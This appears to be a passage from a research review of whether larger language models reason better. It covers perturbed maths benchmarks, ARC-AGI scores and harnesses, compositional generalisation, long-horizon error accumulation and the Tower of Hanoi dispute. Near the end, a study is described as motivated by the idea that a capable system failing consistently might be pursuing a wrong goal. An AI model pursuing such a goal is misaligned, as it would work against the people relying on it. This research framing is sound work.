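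In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models and found much weaker evidence. A model that finds a problem hard will probably find all fifty of its variants hard, so the variants can't be treated as independent questions. After allowing for this, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers on average, contrary to the original study's assumption. When the analysis accounted for the larger numbers, only four of the eight changes remained significant, which suggests that some models had trouble with the arithmetic rather than the altered wording.

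A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, and 100 original problems are too few to detect a small drop in each model. The decline across so many models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all tested on the same problems. If the 100 originals happened to be slightly easier than their variants, every model would appear to get worse. The retest did not cover the irrelevant clauses, so its criticism does not apply to that part of the original study.

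These results don't clearly show whether larger models hold up better. The eight affected models had roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, and all 20 had fewer than 30 billion. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model still got worse on the variants, although larger numbers seemed to affect it less than most of the others. Długosz and colleagues suggest that its higher parameter count may explain this, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically for mathematics behaved similarly.

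Training can change these scores a lot without changing a model's size. In *From Reasoning to Code*, Pennino and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. On a harder version of GSM-Symbolic, a standard form of this training lowered accuracy from 59% to 20% when the prompt contained one solved example. A modified form raised accuracy from 30% to 67% when the prompt contained no example.

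Długosz and colleagues did not include recent models, but *A2RBench* (2026), a related test, did. It generates abstract reasoning puzzles automatically and can replace their familiar symbols with others. On 108 of its puzzles, GPT-5 solved 38%, while its successors GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 solved 18% and 23%. GPT-5 also wrote about three times as many tokens per puzzle. Comparing model generations cannot isolate the effect of size, but it shows that a newer release can do worse on unfamiliar puzzles. One plausible reason is that the newer models write out less reasoning.

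### Puzzles built to be unfamiliar

The ARC-AGI benchmarks go further and are designed to make every question unfamiliar. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) described the first version, then five years old, as still unbeaten. That year's contest had raised the best score on its hidden puzzles from 33% to 55.5%. Much of the gain came from having models write small programs for the puzzles or from training them further on each puzzle's own examples.

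Large models without reasoning training did not lead on these puzzles. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model, in February 2025 without training it to reason at length before answering. Three months later, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) listed the top performers on a second, harder set of puzzles. All were reasoning models except two systems from earlier ARC contests. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 53% of the first set, while a contest program from 2020 solved 17%. The list is only indirect evidence about the effect of model size, because it leaves out lower-scoring models such as GPT-4.5 and gives no parameter counts.

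On the second set, ARC-AGI-2, the best model scored 3.0% in May 2025, and the benchmark's creators treated anything under 5% as noise. By March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) listed scores of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 95.0% for its own GPT-6 Astra, so the 3.0% was not a lasting limit of language models.

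A third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal by trial. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, made sure that people could solve every game. When it released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, according to the April revision of its paper. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard harness.

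A harness is the software that gives a model information, manages its memory and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's Standard harness is deliberately minimal and the same for every company's models. The model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed for the model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories so the model can keep using them. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses on the same day, at six levels of reasoning effort.

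| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Every figure in this table comes from the same model, so parameter count cannot explain the differences. On the Standard harness, maximum reasoning effort nearly doubled the score compared with none. Effort hardly mattered on the Provider Adapter, where Astra with no reasoning effort still beat its best Standard result by 34 points. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less than the best Standard run, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

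Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already shown a similar effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score tripled when the harness retained its reasoning and condensed long histories. TNW's news article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, eight times Sol's score, so the harness accounts for only part of the widely reported jump.

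The rises on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 show that systems built on language models can solve puzzles designed to be new to them. In a run on the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of the levels, so it was not relying on blind trial and error. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

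The puzzles may also have become more familiar to models over time, because ARC Prize publishes some of them and developers can train on similar ones. Eight systems have scores on both the public and the hidden puzzles of the first version, and all did worse on the hidden ones, by 5 to 38 points. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* attributes this gap to the hidden set being harder, but scores like these cannot show how much familiarity with the public puzzles also contributed.

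These rises compare model generations, the successive record holders came from different companies, and OpenAI has not published Astra's size, so none of them measures the effect of adding parameters. A cheap model can also do well. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview solved 33.6% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at 23 cents each, while Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37.6% at $2.20. Larger models may have contributed to the progress, but showing this would require a controlled comparison of model sizes with the same reasoning effort and harness.

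## Can larger models combine steps they can do separately?

The question "In what year was the composer of *The Magic Flute* born?" has two parts. To answer it, a model has to know that Mozart wrote the opera and that Mozart was born in 1756. It may answer both parts correctly when asked separately and still get the combined question wrong. Researchers call the share of such failures the compositionality gap:

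compositionality gap = questions with both parts right but the whole wrong ÷ questions with both parts right

The gap can stay the same while scores rise. Suppose a small model gets both parts right on 80 of 100 questions, and the whole question right on 60 of those 80. Its gap is 20 out of 80, or 25%. A larger model recalls more facts, so it gets both parts right on 92 questions and the whole question right on 69 of those. It answers nine more questions correctly, but its gap is still 25% because it is no better at combining the facts.

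Early results on model size were mixed. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues of semantic parsing, the translation of sentences into a formal language. When they trained models further on this task (fine-tuning), larger models generally did no better on new combinations, and sometimes did worse. When they instead just put solved examples in the prompt, larger models did better, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them.

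### Two tasks in one prompt

In *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, Xu, Shi and Liang (2024) gave language models solved examples of two simple tasks, then a problem that required both. In one pair of tasks, an asterisk means "write this word in capitals" and brackets mean "swap these two words", so "( * bell * ford )" should become "FORD BELL". The table gives the percentage of combined problems that the Llama 2 models got right. For the last column, the prompt contained solved examples of the combined task.

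| Combined tasks | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion | 70 billion, with combined examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise a word; add one to a number | 74 | 69 | 97 | 100 |
| Put a verb in the past tense; add one to a number | 32 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Capitalise two words and swap them | 7 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| Add two numbers written as words and capitalise the result | 3 | 23 | 44 | 100 |
| Put verbs in the past tense and swap them | 0 | 1 | 62 | 98 |
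| Replace words with their opposites and swap them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37 |
| Two arithmetic operations in sequence | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

In the first two rows, each task applies to a different part of the input, so "684 cat" becomes "685 CAT". In the remaining rows, both tasks apply to the same material. Xu and colleagues conclude that larger models get better at the first kind of combination but generally not at the second.

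Llama 2 gained 21 to 61 points on three of the five harder combinations between 13 and 70 billion parameters, but larger models did not always score higher. In the older Llama 1 family, the model with 65 billion parameters scored 13%, 2% and 5% on those same three combinations, while the one with 30 billion scored 16%, 31% and 46%.

The worst results on combined tasks are much lower than errors on the separate tasks can explain. The largest Llama 2 model solved 43% of the problems in one arithmetic task and 90% in another when tested on them separately. If errors were independent, it would have solved about 39% of the problems that combined the two, but it solved 1%.

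Some of these failures may have occurred because the models misunderstood the prompt, which does not specify that the two symbols can appear together. With a few combined examples, the 70-billion-parameter model scored at least 98% on the first five rows, so it evidently had enough parameters for those tasks. But with those examples, it could have treated the combination as a single new task, so its success does not show that it can combine skills unaided. GPT-4 and Claude 3, which were much stronger models, also failed the example with capitals and swapped words.

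### Matching familiar pieces

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) suggests why models might fail at such combinations. It represents a multi-step task as a graph whose nodes are intermediate results. For 27 × 14, the nodes include 27 × 4 = 108, 27 × 10 = 270 and the sum, 378. A model trained on many of these smaller calculations can get the right answer by matching and joining familiar ones, without having learned a general method of multiplication. It will then fail when a problem contains unfamiliar calculations.

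Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that this did not explain when or why models match pieces. Their paper, which appeared in 2026 as *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, defines the idea precisely enough to predict which new combinations a network will get right.

The basic task has three input tokens and two steps. One table converts the first two tokens into a hidden token, and a second table converts the hidden token and the third input token into the answer. Both tables are random, and the network is given only the inputs and the answer.

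Suppose that "red seven" and "blue two" both lead to the same hidden token. In the training data, "red seven king" and "blue two king" both give "lamp", which is evidence that the two pairs are interchangeable. If the training data also show that "blue two queen" gives "cup", the network can predict "cup" for "red seven queen", even though that input never appeared in training.

Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training data and lead to the same answer in all of them. A training set's coverage consists of every input that one can reach from a training example by swapping equivalent fragments one or more times.

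A version of the GPT-2 language model, trained on 10,000 examples built from 50 tokens, learned new combinations faster when more shared contexts supported them. On inputs with no such support, its accuracy stayed at 2%, no better than random guessing, however long it trained. A single shared context was not enough in practice. About 5,000 examples gave every new combination in the main test at least one, but GPT-2 needed around 20,000 to get them all right within the allotted training time.

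### Why more parameters did not reduce the data needed

The training set must grow quickly as the number of tokens, n, increases. There are n² possible opening pairs, and the network can learn nothing about a pair that never appears, so it needs at least about n² examples. Requiring evidence that pairs are interchangeable raises the number further. A rough count shows by how much:

1. There are n³ possible inputs. If N of them are in the training set, the chance that any one input is included is about N/n³.
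2. Two pairs share a given third token if both resulting inputs are in the training set, which has a chance of (N/n³)². With n possible third tokens, two pairs share N²/n⁵ contexts on average.
3. Each pair has about n others that lead to the same hidden token. It needs k shared contexts with at least one of them, which becomes likely when n × (N²/n⁵)^k reaches about 1.
4. Solving for N gives N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k).

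The exponent is 2 when k = 1, 2.25 when k = 2, and approaches 2.5 as k grows. Chang and colleagues proved this, apart from slowly growing factors. They then measured the exponent using networks of three sizes, by finding how much data each needed to reach 99% accuracy on new combinations.

| Parameters | Two steps | Two parallel steps, then a third | Three steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 2.13 | 2.47 | 2.61 |
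| 96 million | 2.26 | 2.35 | 2.50 |
| 1.5 billion | 2.28 | 2.17 | 2.60 |

At an exponent of 2.26, doubling the number of tokens requires almost five times as much data. The data requirement grew at nearly the same rate for a network with over 20 times as many parameters. Chang and colleagues connect this with a 2024 finding by Yang and colleagues that adding parameters does little to help language models answer questions that link several facts.

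The measurements are not precise enough to rule out a small benefit from larger models. The researchers located each data requirement to within about 25%, and tested only vocabularies of 50 to 200 tokens. A 25% error at one end of that range could shift an exponent by about 0.2. The exponent in the middle column falls by 0.3, which may be a real improvement. Even where the exponents are equal, a larger network could still need somewhat less data at every vocabulary size, because the exponent measures only how fast the requirement grows.

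The random tables also limit how far the result applies. They contain no rules for a network to discover, such as that order does not matter in addition, and the two steps use different tables, so learning one does not help with the other. Language and mathematics have many such regularities. The 2026 version defines pattern matching as generalisation within the coverage, so by definition pattern matching cannot go further. The experiments showed that these networks did not go further by other means, and that a twentyfold increase in size did not noticeably slow the growth in the data they needed.

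Models fail more seriously on a slightly changed task, in which the second token affects the answer twice, once through the hidden token and once directly. "Red seven" and "blue two" are no longer interchangeable, even if they lead to the same hidden token, because "seven" and "two" also affect the second step. GPT-2 failed to learn all the new combinations within the usual training time, even with almost every combination in its training data. The version with 1.5 billion parameters did no better. After extremely long training, a GPT-2 network reached 96% accuracy, but it had learned a separate representation of the hidden token for each value of the second token.

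### When larger networks do learn to combine

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They built each task from a few modules, which are grids of numbers, chosen from a larger set. Multiplying each chosen grid by a strength and adding the results produces a small network that converts one list of numbers into another. They then trained an ordinary neural network to imitate these small networks, giving it the input numbers and a description of which modules to combine.

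The network did better on combinations left out of training as the number of training tasks increased. With enough training tasks, making the network larger also helped. When each task combined up to three of 16 modules, the network's R² on new combinations was between 0.95 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. This held for six ways of describing the task, including a sentence that named the modules and a set of solved examples, although some descriptions required a larger network.

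Redhardt and colleagues prove that a general solution exists whose number of artificial neurons grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Doubling the modules from 16 to 32 roughly doubles the size of this solution, but it raises the number of possible three-module combinations from 560 to 4,960, so a network that memorised every combination would have to store almost nine times as many. The proof helps explain why a larger network could learn the general solution instead of memorising its training tasks, although it does not guarantee that training will find that solution.

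Success also requires the training tasks to cover the possible combinations well enough. At a minimum, each module has to appear in training. The modules must also be connected, meaning that they can't be divided into groups that never combine with each other. If modules 1 to 8 combined only with one another, and so did modules 9 to 16, the training data would not show how the two groups fit together.

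Redhardt and colleagues require only that the modules have appeared and mixed. This is weaker than Chang and colleagues' coverage condition, which requires each fragment to have shared enough contexts with an interchangeable one. Random tables require the stricter condition because knowing one entry doesn't help with the next.

In both studies, ordinary networks learned to handle combinations that were missing from their training data, and the data they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible combinations. In Chang's two-step task, the data requirement grew as about n^2.26, while the number of possible inputs grew as n³. Neither study found that networks could handle a part that was missing from training altogether. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) similarly found that the variety of training images mattered more than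 their number.

The studies also measured the effect of size differently. Redhardt and colleagues enlarged networks from about 100,000 parameters and measured how accuracy changed. Chang and colleagues started with 68 million parameters and measured how much data the networks needed. Both sets of results would fit the explanation that size may help until a network is large enough to represent the general solution, after which the data become the main constraint. Neither study tested this on a single task across the whole range of sizes.

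Chang's modified task is harder to reconcile with the optimistic view, because adding parameters did not help even though nearly all combinations appeared in training. For some tasks, then, training on all the parts and most of their combinations is not enough.

### New sequences with familiar results

A network can get a new combination of steps right without combining them, if it has already learned another combination that gives the same result. For example, sorting the letters of "banana", keeping only the vowels, and finding the most common letter gives "a" whatever the order of the three operations. A network that has learned one order can therefore get another right.

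In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers to apply sequences of functions and tested them on sequences missing from training. Some models gave only the final output, while others also wrote out the result of each function.

In one experiment, the functions were random one-to-one substitutions of letters, so different sequences almost never had the same effect. Models that gave only the final output scored 0% on new sequences, even those with just two functions, while models that wrote out the result of each function were almost perfect.

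With ordinary string functions such as sorting, the models that gave only the final output seemed far more capable. The researchers then varied how many test sequences had a counterpart in training that gave the same result on at least some inputs. Accuracy was 4% when none did and 70% when all did. When they instead counted two sequences as equivalent only if they agreed on at least 95% of inputs, accuracy on supposedly new sequences was 84%, because many partial overlaps remained. A benchmark that ignores these overlaps can therefore make a model look much better at combining steps than it is.

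Pruthi and colleagues also varied where each function appeared in the sequence. All the models did worse the more a function's usual positions in the test differed from those in training. This included the models that wrote out their steps, so writing out steps did not remove the need for varied training data.

The 0% score seems to contradict Redhardt's results, in which networks produced correct final outputs for new combinations without writing intermediate steps. The kind of combination may explain the difference. Redhardt's modules are added together, so their order does not matter, and their number can grow large. Pruthi's experiments use six functions in a fixed order, each of which needs the previous one's output. Neither paper tests this explanation.

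The evidence on size is limited because most of Pruthi's models had only three layers. Models with 12 layers showed a similar pattern, and so did Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters after further training. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters got better at predicting the output of computer programs after training on other programs that did the same job, but improved very little on programs whose function was missing from that training. These tests show that the problem also occurs in larger models, but they are not a controlled comparison of sizes.

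### Steps that interfere with one another

*What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) tests the effect of size more clearly, by training seven Transformers on the same 30 million examples. Each problem shows two 6-by-6 grids of digits, and the model must find a series of moves that turns the first into the second. A move can shift or swap whole rows or columns, or rotate a small block. The training problems require one to nine moves.

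The study used two main tests. The ordinary test contains new problems made the same way as the training problems, except that some are longer. In the harder test, called TranSGrid, many problems contain groups of three to five moves that largely cancel out, changing only a few cells. To solve these, a model has to account for how moves interact as well as what each one does. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

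| Parameters | Ordinary test | TranSGrid | Gap in points | TranSGrid, five to eight moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 million | 25.8 | 16.1 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 million | 35.8 | 18.1 | 17.7 | 4.9 |
| 7.5 million | 61.9 | 26.8 | 35.0 | 12.9 |
| 11.1 million | 71.3 | 32.1 | 39.2 | 19.7 |
| 44.3 million | 73.9 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 27.9 |
| 59.0 million | 78.3 | 50.4 | 27.9 | 45.0 |
| 88.4 million | 79.6 | 55.3 | 24.3 | 54.3 |

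Each increase in model size helped, but up to 11 million parameters the models improved faster on ordinary problems, so the gap widened. Beyond that size, the gap narrowed. A researcher who tested only the four smallest models or only the four largest would have missed this reversal.

The ordinary test accounts for part of the narrowing, because a quarter of its problems use 10 to 12 moves, more than any training problem, and the models' scores level off near 80%. The problems in the last column avoid this difficulty because they use no more moves than those in training. The largest model solved 54% of them and the smallest 1%, so size made a large difference. On TranSGrid problems with nine to twelve moves, even the largest model solved only 16%.

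The researchers also tested problems of up to nine steps in which the moves acted on separate parts of the grid, to minimize interference between them. The largest model's score rose from 55% to 78%, and the 7.5-million-parameter model's from 27% to 71%, so interaction between the moves was a major source of difficulty. Giving the models every move except the last also helped, though less than Qi and colleagues suggest in their summary. With this help, the largest model solved 65% of problems when allowed one answer, and came close to its score on the ordinary test only when allowed eight.

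Size seems to help more in these results than in Chang's, perhaps because the tasks differ. A rotation follows the same rule everywhere on the grid, which gives a larger network a pattern to learn, while Chang's tables are random and have no similar pattern.

### What one pass through the network can compute

A Transformer can also complete only a limited number of dependent steps before it produces a token. Its layers run in order, and each one gathers information from different parts of the text, performs a calculation, and passes the results to the next. If one step needs the answer to another, an earlier layer must have computed that answer. For the question about *The Magic Flute*, the network has to identify Mozart early enough for a later layer to supply his year of birth. It may fail even if it has stored both facts, because the layers that could use the name have already run.

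A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of rounds of calculation in one pass. Some chains of steps need fewer rounds than steps because several steps can be worked on at once. For example, a network could combine eight fixed substitutions in pairs, then combine the four results in pairs, and then the last two, which takes three rounds instead of eight. Computer scientists widely believe that some long calculations cannot be shortened enough in this way, although proofs usually rest on unproven assumptions. For such calculations, problems beyond a certain length will be too long for a model with a fixed number of layers to solve in one pass.

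Adding parameters raises this limit only if they go into extra layers, because widening the network adds no rounds. Doubling the layers doubles the number of rounds, but the number is still fixed. Pruthi's 3-layer and 12-layer models had similar results, which suggests that training may not find a method that uses the extra depth.

Writing out the steps relaxes the limit because each word a language model writes becomes part of its input. Once it has written "Mozart", the remaining question needs only one fact. Each token requires another pass through all the layers, so a model with 50 layers that writes 200 tokens before its answer completes about 10,000 rounds of calculation in sequence, without any additional parameters. However, writing out the steps uses more inference compute (the computation used while answering), and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

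Written steps can also reduce the amount of training data needed. When Chang and colleagues trained networks to write the hidden tokens, the exponent for three-step chains fell from about 2.6 to 1.8. The exponent was then nearly the same for two, three and five steps, because writing each result turned a long chain into a series of single steps. On the task where the second token affects the answer twice, written steps improved accuracy, but the networks still failed to learn all the new combinations.

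## Do larger models stay correct over many steps?

When a model writes out its steps, each one may be easy, but getting hundreds right in a row is hard. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how model size affects accuracy over many steps. Its experiments test only execution (carrying out the steps), not planning (deciding which steps to take).

### From step accuracy to task length

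A model's horizon length is the number of steps it can complete without error at a stated success rate. As with any task of many parts, the chance of getting H steps right in a row is p^H. Setting this equal to the required success rate s and solving for H gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The formula assumes that p, the accuracy per step, stays the same throughout the task, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake.

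| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | under 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore give a false impression that progress is slowing. High reliability still limits a model to much shorter tasks. With 99.9% accuracy per step, it has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps without an error, but a 99% chance of completing only ten.

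When accuracy is already high, halving the error rate per step doubles the horizon. The formula doesn't show whether larger models make fewer errors per step.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. They sent one word per turn, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. If the first two words are "table" (40) and "river" (−15), the correct replies are 40 and 25. The model needs no knowledge beyond the dictionary and doesn't have to plan the steps itself.

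The test covered Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, all told to answer without writing out their reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. The larger models kept the running total correct for many more turns, and the gain showed no sign of shrinking as size increased, although there were too few sizes to fit a scaling law. Even the best model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

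This is good evidence that size helps with long tasks, because the larger models could not have done better by knowing more facts or choosing a better plan. But the comparison, like any between models in a released family, is not perfectly controlled.

Why size helps here is unclear. A larger network may perform the same calculation in several places at once, so that the errors partly cancel out. Sinha and colleagues tried to imitate this by having the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model answer many times and taking the most common total, but this helped only slightly. They also tested the parts of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers throughout the test. They slowly got worse when they had to add each new number to their own previous total, and did worse still when they also had to look the number up. Most of the difficulty therefore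 came from keeping track of the total.

### Errors that lead to more errors

If accuracy were constant, a 15-turn horizon would correspond to 95.5% per turn. The 32-billion-parameter model began close to 100%, so its accuracy must have fallen as it went along. The conversation might have grown too long for it, or its earlier mistakes might have led it to make more.

To tell these apart, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier replies were wrong, then checked its reply at turn 100. They counted the reply as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

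When the history contained no errors, any drop in accuracy after the first turn had to come from the length of the conversation. This drop was smaller in larger models and almost disappeared in three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3). Accuracy at turn 100 was lower when the history contained errors, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. This tendency to make more errors after seeing one's own, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, was just as present in the largest models.

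Increasing model size therefore solved one problem but not the other. The other probably remains because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most probable way, and a conversation full of wrong totals will probably continue with another wrong total. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their prompt, which lets them learn from solved examples, but here the prompt contains a pattern of mistakes.

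Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier reply in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing the task, which may weaken its tendency to continue the earlier text. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn separately. Its written reasoning did not refer back to its earlier answers. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not remove the effect in Gemma 3, so writing out steps may not be enough without reinforcement learning.

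Other remedies worked less well. Showing the model only its most recent turns improved accuracy, but this is possible only because the task never needs anything older than the last total. Asking models to check their previous answers gave mixed results, because the checking used up the context window and introduced new mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three tests of agents (models that carry out tasks through a series of actions) to see whether the effect also occurs outside sums. About 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, looked like self-conditioning. The share was 33% in WebShop, which simulates online shopping, and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for a general assistant. These are rough estimates, because judging whether a step in these tasks was wrong is partly subjective.

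An early mistake can also ruin a task without making the model more error-prone. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of agent failures, describes cases where a small mistake, such as a missing filter in a database query, produces a faulty table that all later steps reuse. The final answer may then be wrong even if every later step is correct in itself, so a model without self-conditioning could still fail this way.

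### Many steps in a single reply

Sinha and colleagues also sent many words at once and searched for the longest list a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion, failed on lists of more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, handled lists of over 100. Reasoning therefore helped far more here than hundreds of billions of parameters did.

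This fits the limit on what a network can compute in one pass, but does not prove the limit caused the failures. Numbers can in principle be added in parallel, so a network might learn to sum long lists in a fixed number of layers. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which mathematicians generally believe have no such shortcut. Without written reasoning, no model could reliably multiply even two matrices.

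Among reasoning models, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432, Grok 4 handled 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120. By the horizon formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.99% per word. The developers have not published these models' sizes, so the differences between them are weak evidence about the effect of parameter count. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models still lasted more turns than smaller ones when they reasoned first and were given ten words per turn.

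A running total is much simpler than most real work. Sinha and colleagues say that progress on their task is necessary for long real tasks but not sufficient. Real tasks involve many possible actions, steps of unequal difficulty and often several good plans. People and models can also undo some mistakes in real tasks, whereas this test treats the first error as final. The results are for models from 2025 and might change with further training on the task.

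Later studies have varied the task. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had language models carry out MD5, a procedure that turns a file into a short fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on the last. If a single error ruined the result, a 50% success rate would require 99.65% accuracy per call. The study presents its result as evidence against pessimism about compounding errors, but it made the arithmetic reliable by repeating small operations and comparing the answers, so the result does not measure the model's unaided accuracy. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which used the same four sizes of Qwen3 as Sinha's team, notes that models in the MD5 study sometimes lost track of which round they were in because they never wrote the number down. In its own test, models wrote the count at every step and did not lose it.

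### The dispute over collapsing puzzles

The distinction between planning and execution also matters to a dispute that began in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles with adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of N discs takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles that minimum.

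Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Each pair shares the same underlying model, so these comparisons vary reasoning and hold size constant. On the easiest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain level of difficulty both versions scored close to zero. As the puzzles approached that level, the reasoning models wrote less, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them a correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

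Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests. Each move takes about ten tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens only leaves room to list the moves for 12 or 13 discs, and models sometimes stopped early, saying the full list would be too long. In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without breaking certain rules. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the original study counted these cases as failures. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, they nearly always succeeded, though there were few trials.

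Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, but neither objection explains most of the collapse. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine discs, well within the output limit. Apple's revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* leaves out the impossible puzzles and the towers of more than 12 discs. The models still began to collapse at seven or eight discs and at three pairs of people. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before a model could have reached the output limit.

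Sinha and colleagues interpret the collapse as a failure of execution. The models evidently had the plan for the Tower of Hanoi, since they followed it correctly for many moves before making an error. This would also explain why putting an algorithm in the prompt did not help, since the models already had one.

The horizon formula shows how occasional errors could look like a collapse. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles, which corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move if the chance of error is the same at every move. With that same accuracy per move, it would solve 43% of puzzles with seven discs, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten.

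Failed execution does not fully explain the collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed River Crossing puzzles that need only 11 moves, getting no further than about the fourth, and rare slips would not add up over so few moves. On the Tower of Hanoi, it made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs but lasted more than 100 moves with 10, which a constant error rate would not predict. Lawsen's test with programs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are very common and the models may have memorised one. None of these experiments varied the number of parameters, so the collapse is evidence of a limit in the models tested but not of a limit to scaling.

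### Are larger models' errors less consistent?

Two models with the same error rate can fail in different ways. One may give the same wrong answer every time, while the other gives a different answer on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of failure dominates as models grow. They split a model's error into two parts. The bias part arises when its typical answer is wrong, and the variance part arises when its answers scatter around the typical one. Error-incoherence is the second part as a share of the total:

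error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means all its errors are random. Hägele and colleagues studied this distinction because a very capable system that fails consistently might be pursuing a wrong goal, while one that fails at random is more likely to cause accidents.

Hägele and colleagues asked Qwen3 models of several sizes the same exam-style questions at least 30 times each, with reasoning switched on. They sorted the questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter model had reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. The random share of their error, called error-incoherence, fell with size on easy questions but rose on the hardest ones, although the researchers describe the rise as noisy. In a separate experiment, they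 trained small Transformers to imitate a step-by-step method for finding the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so a growing share of the remaining error was random.

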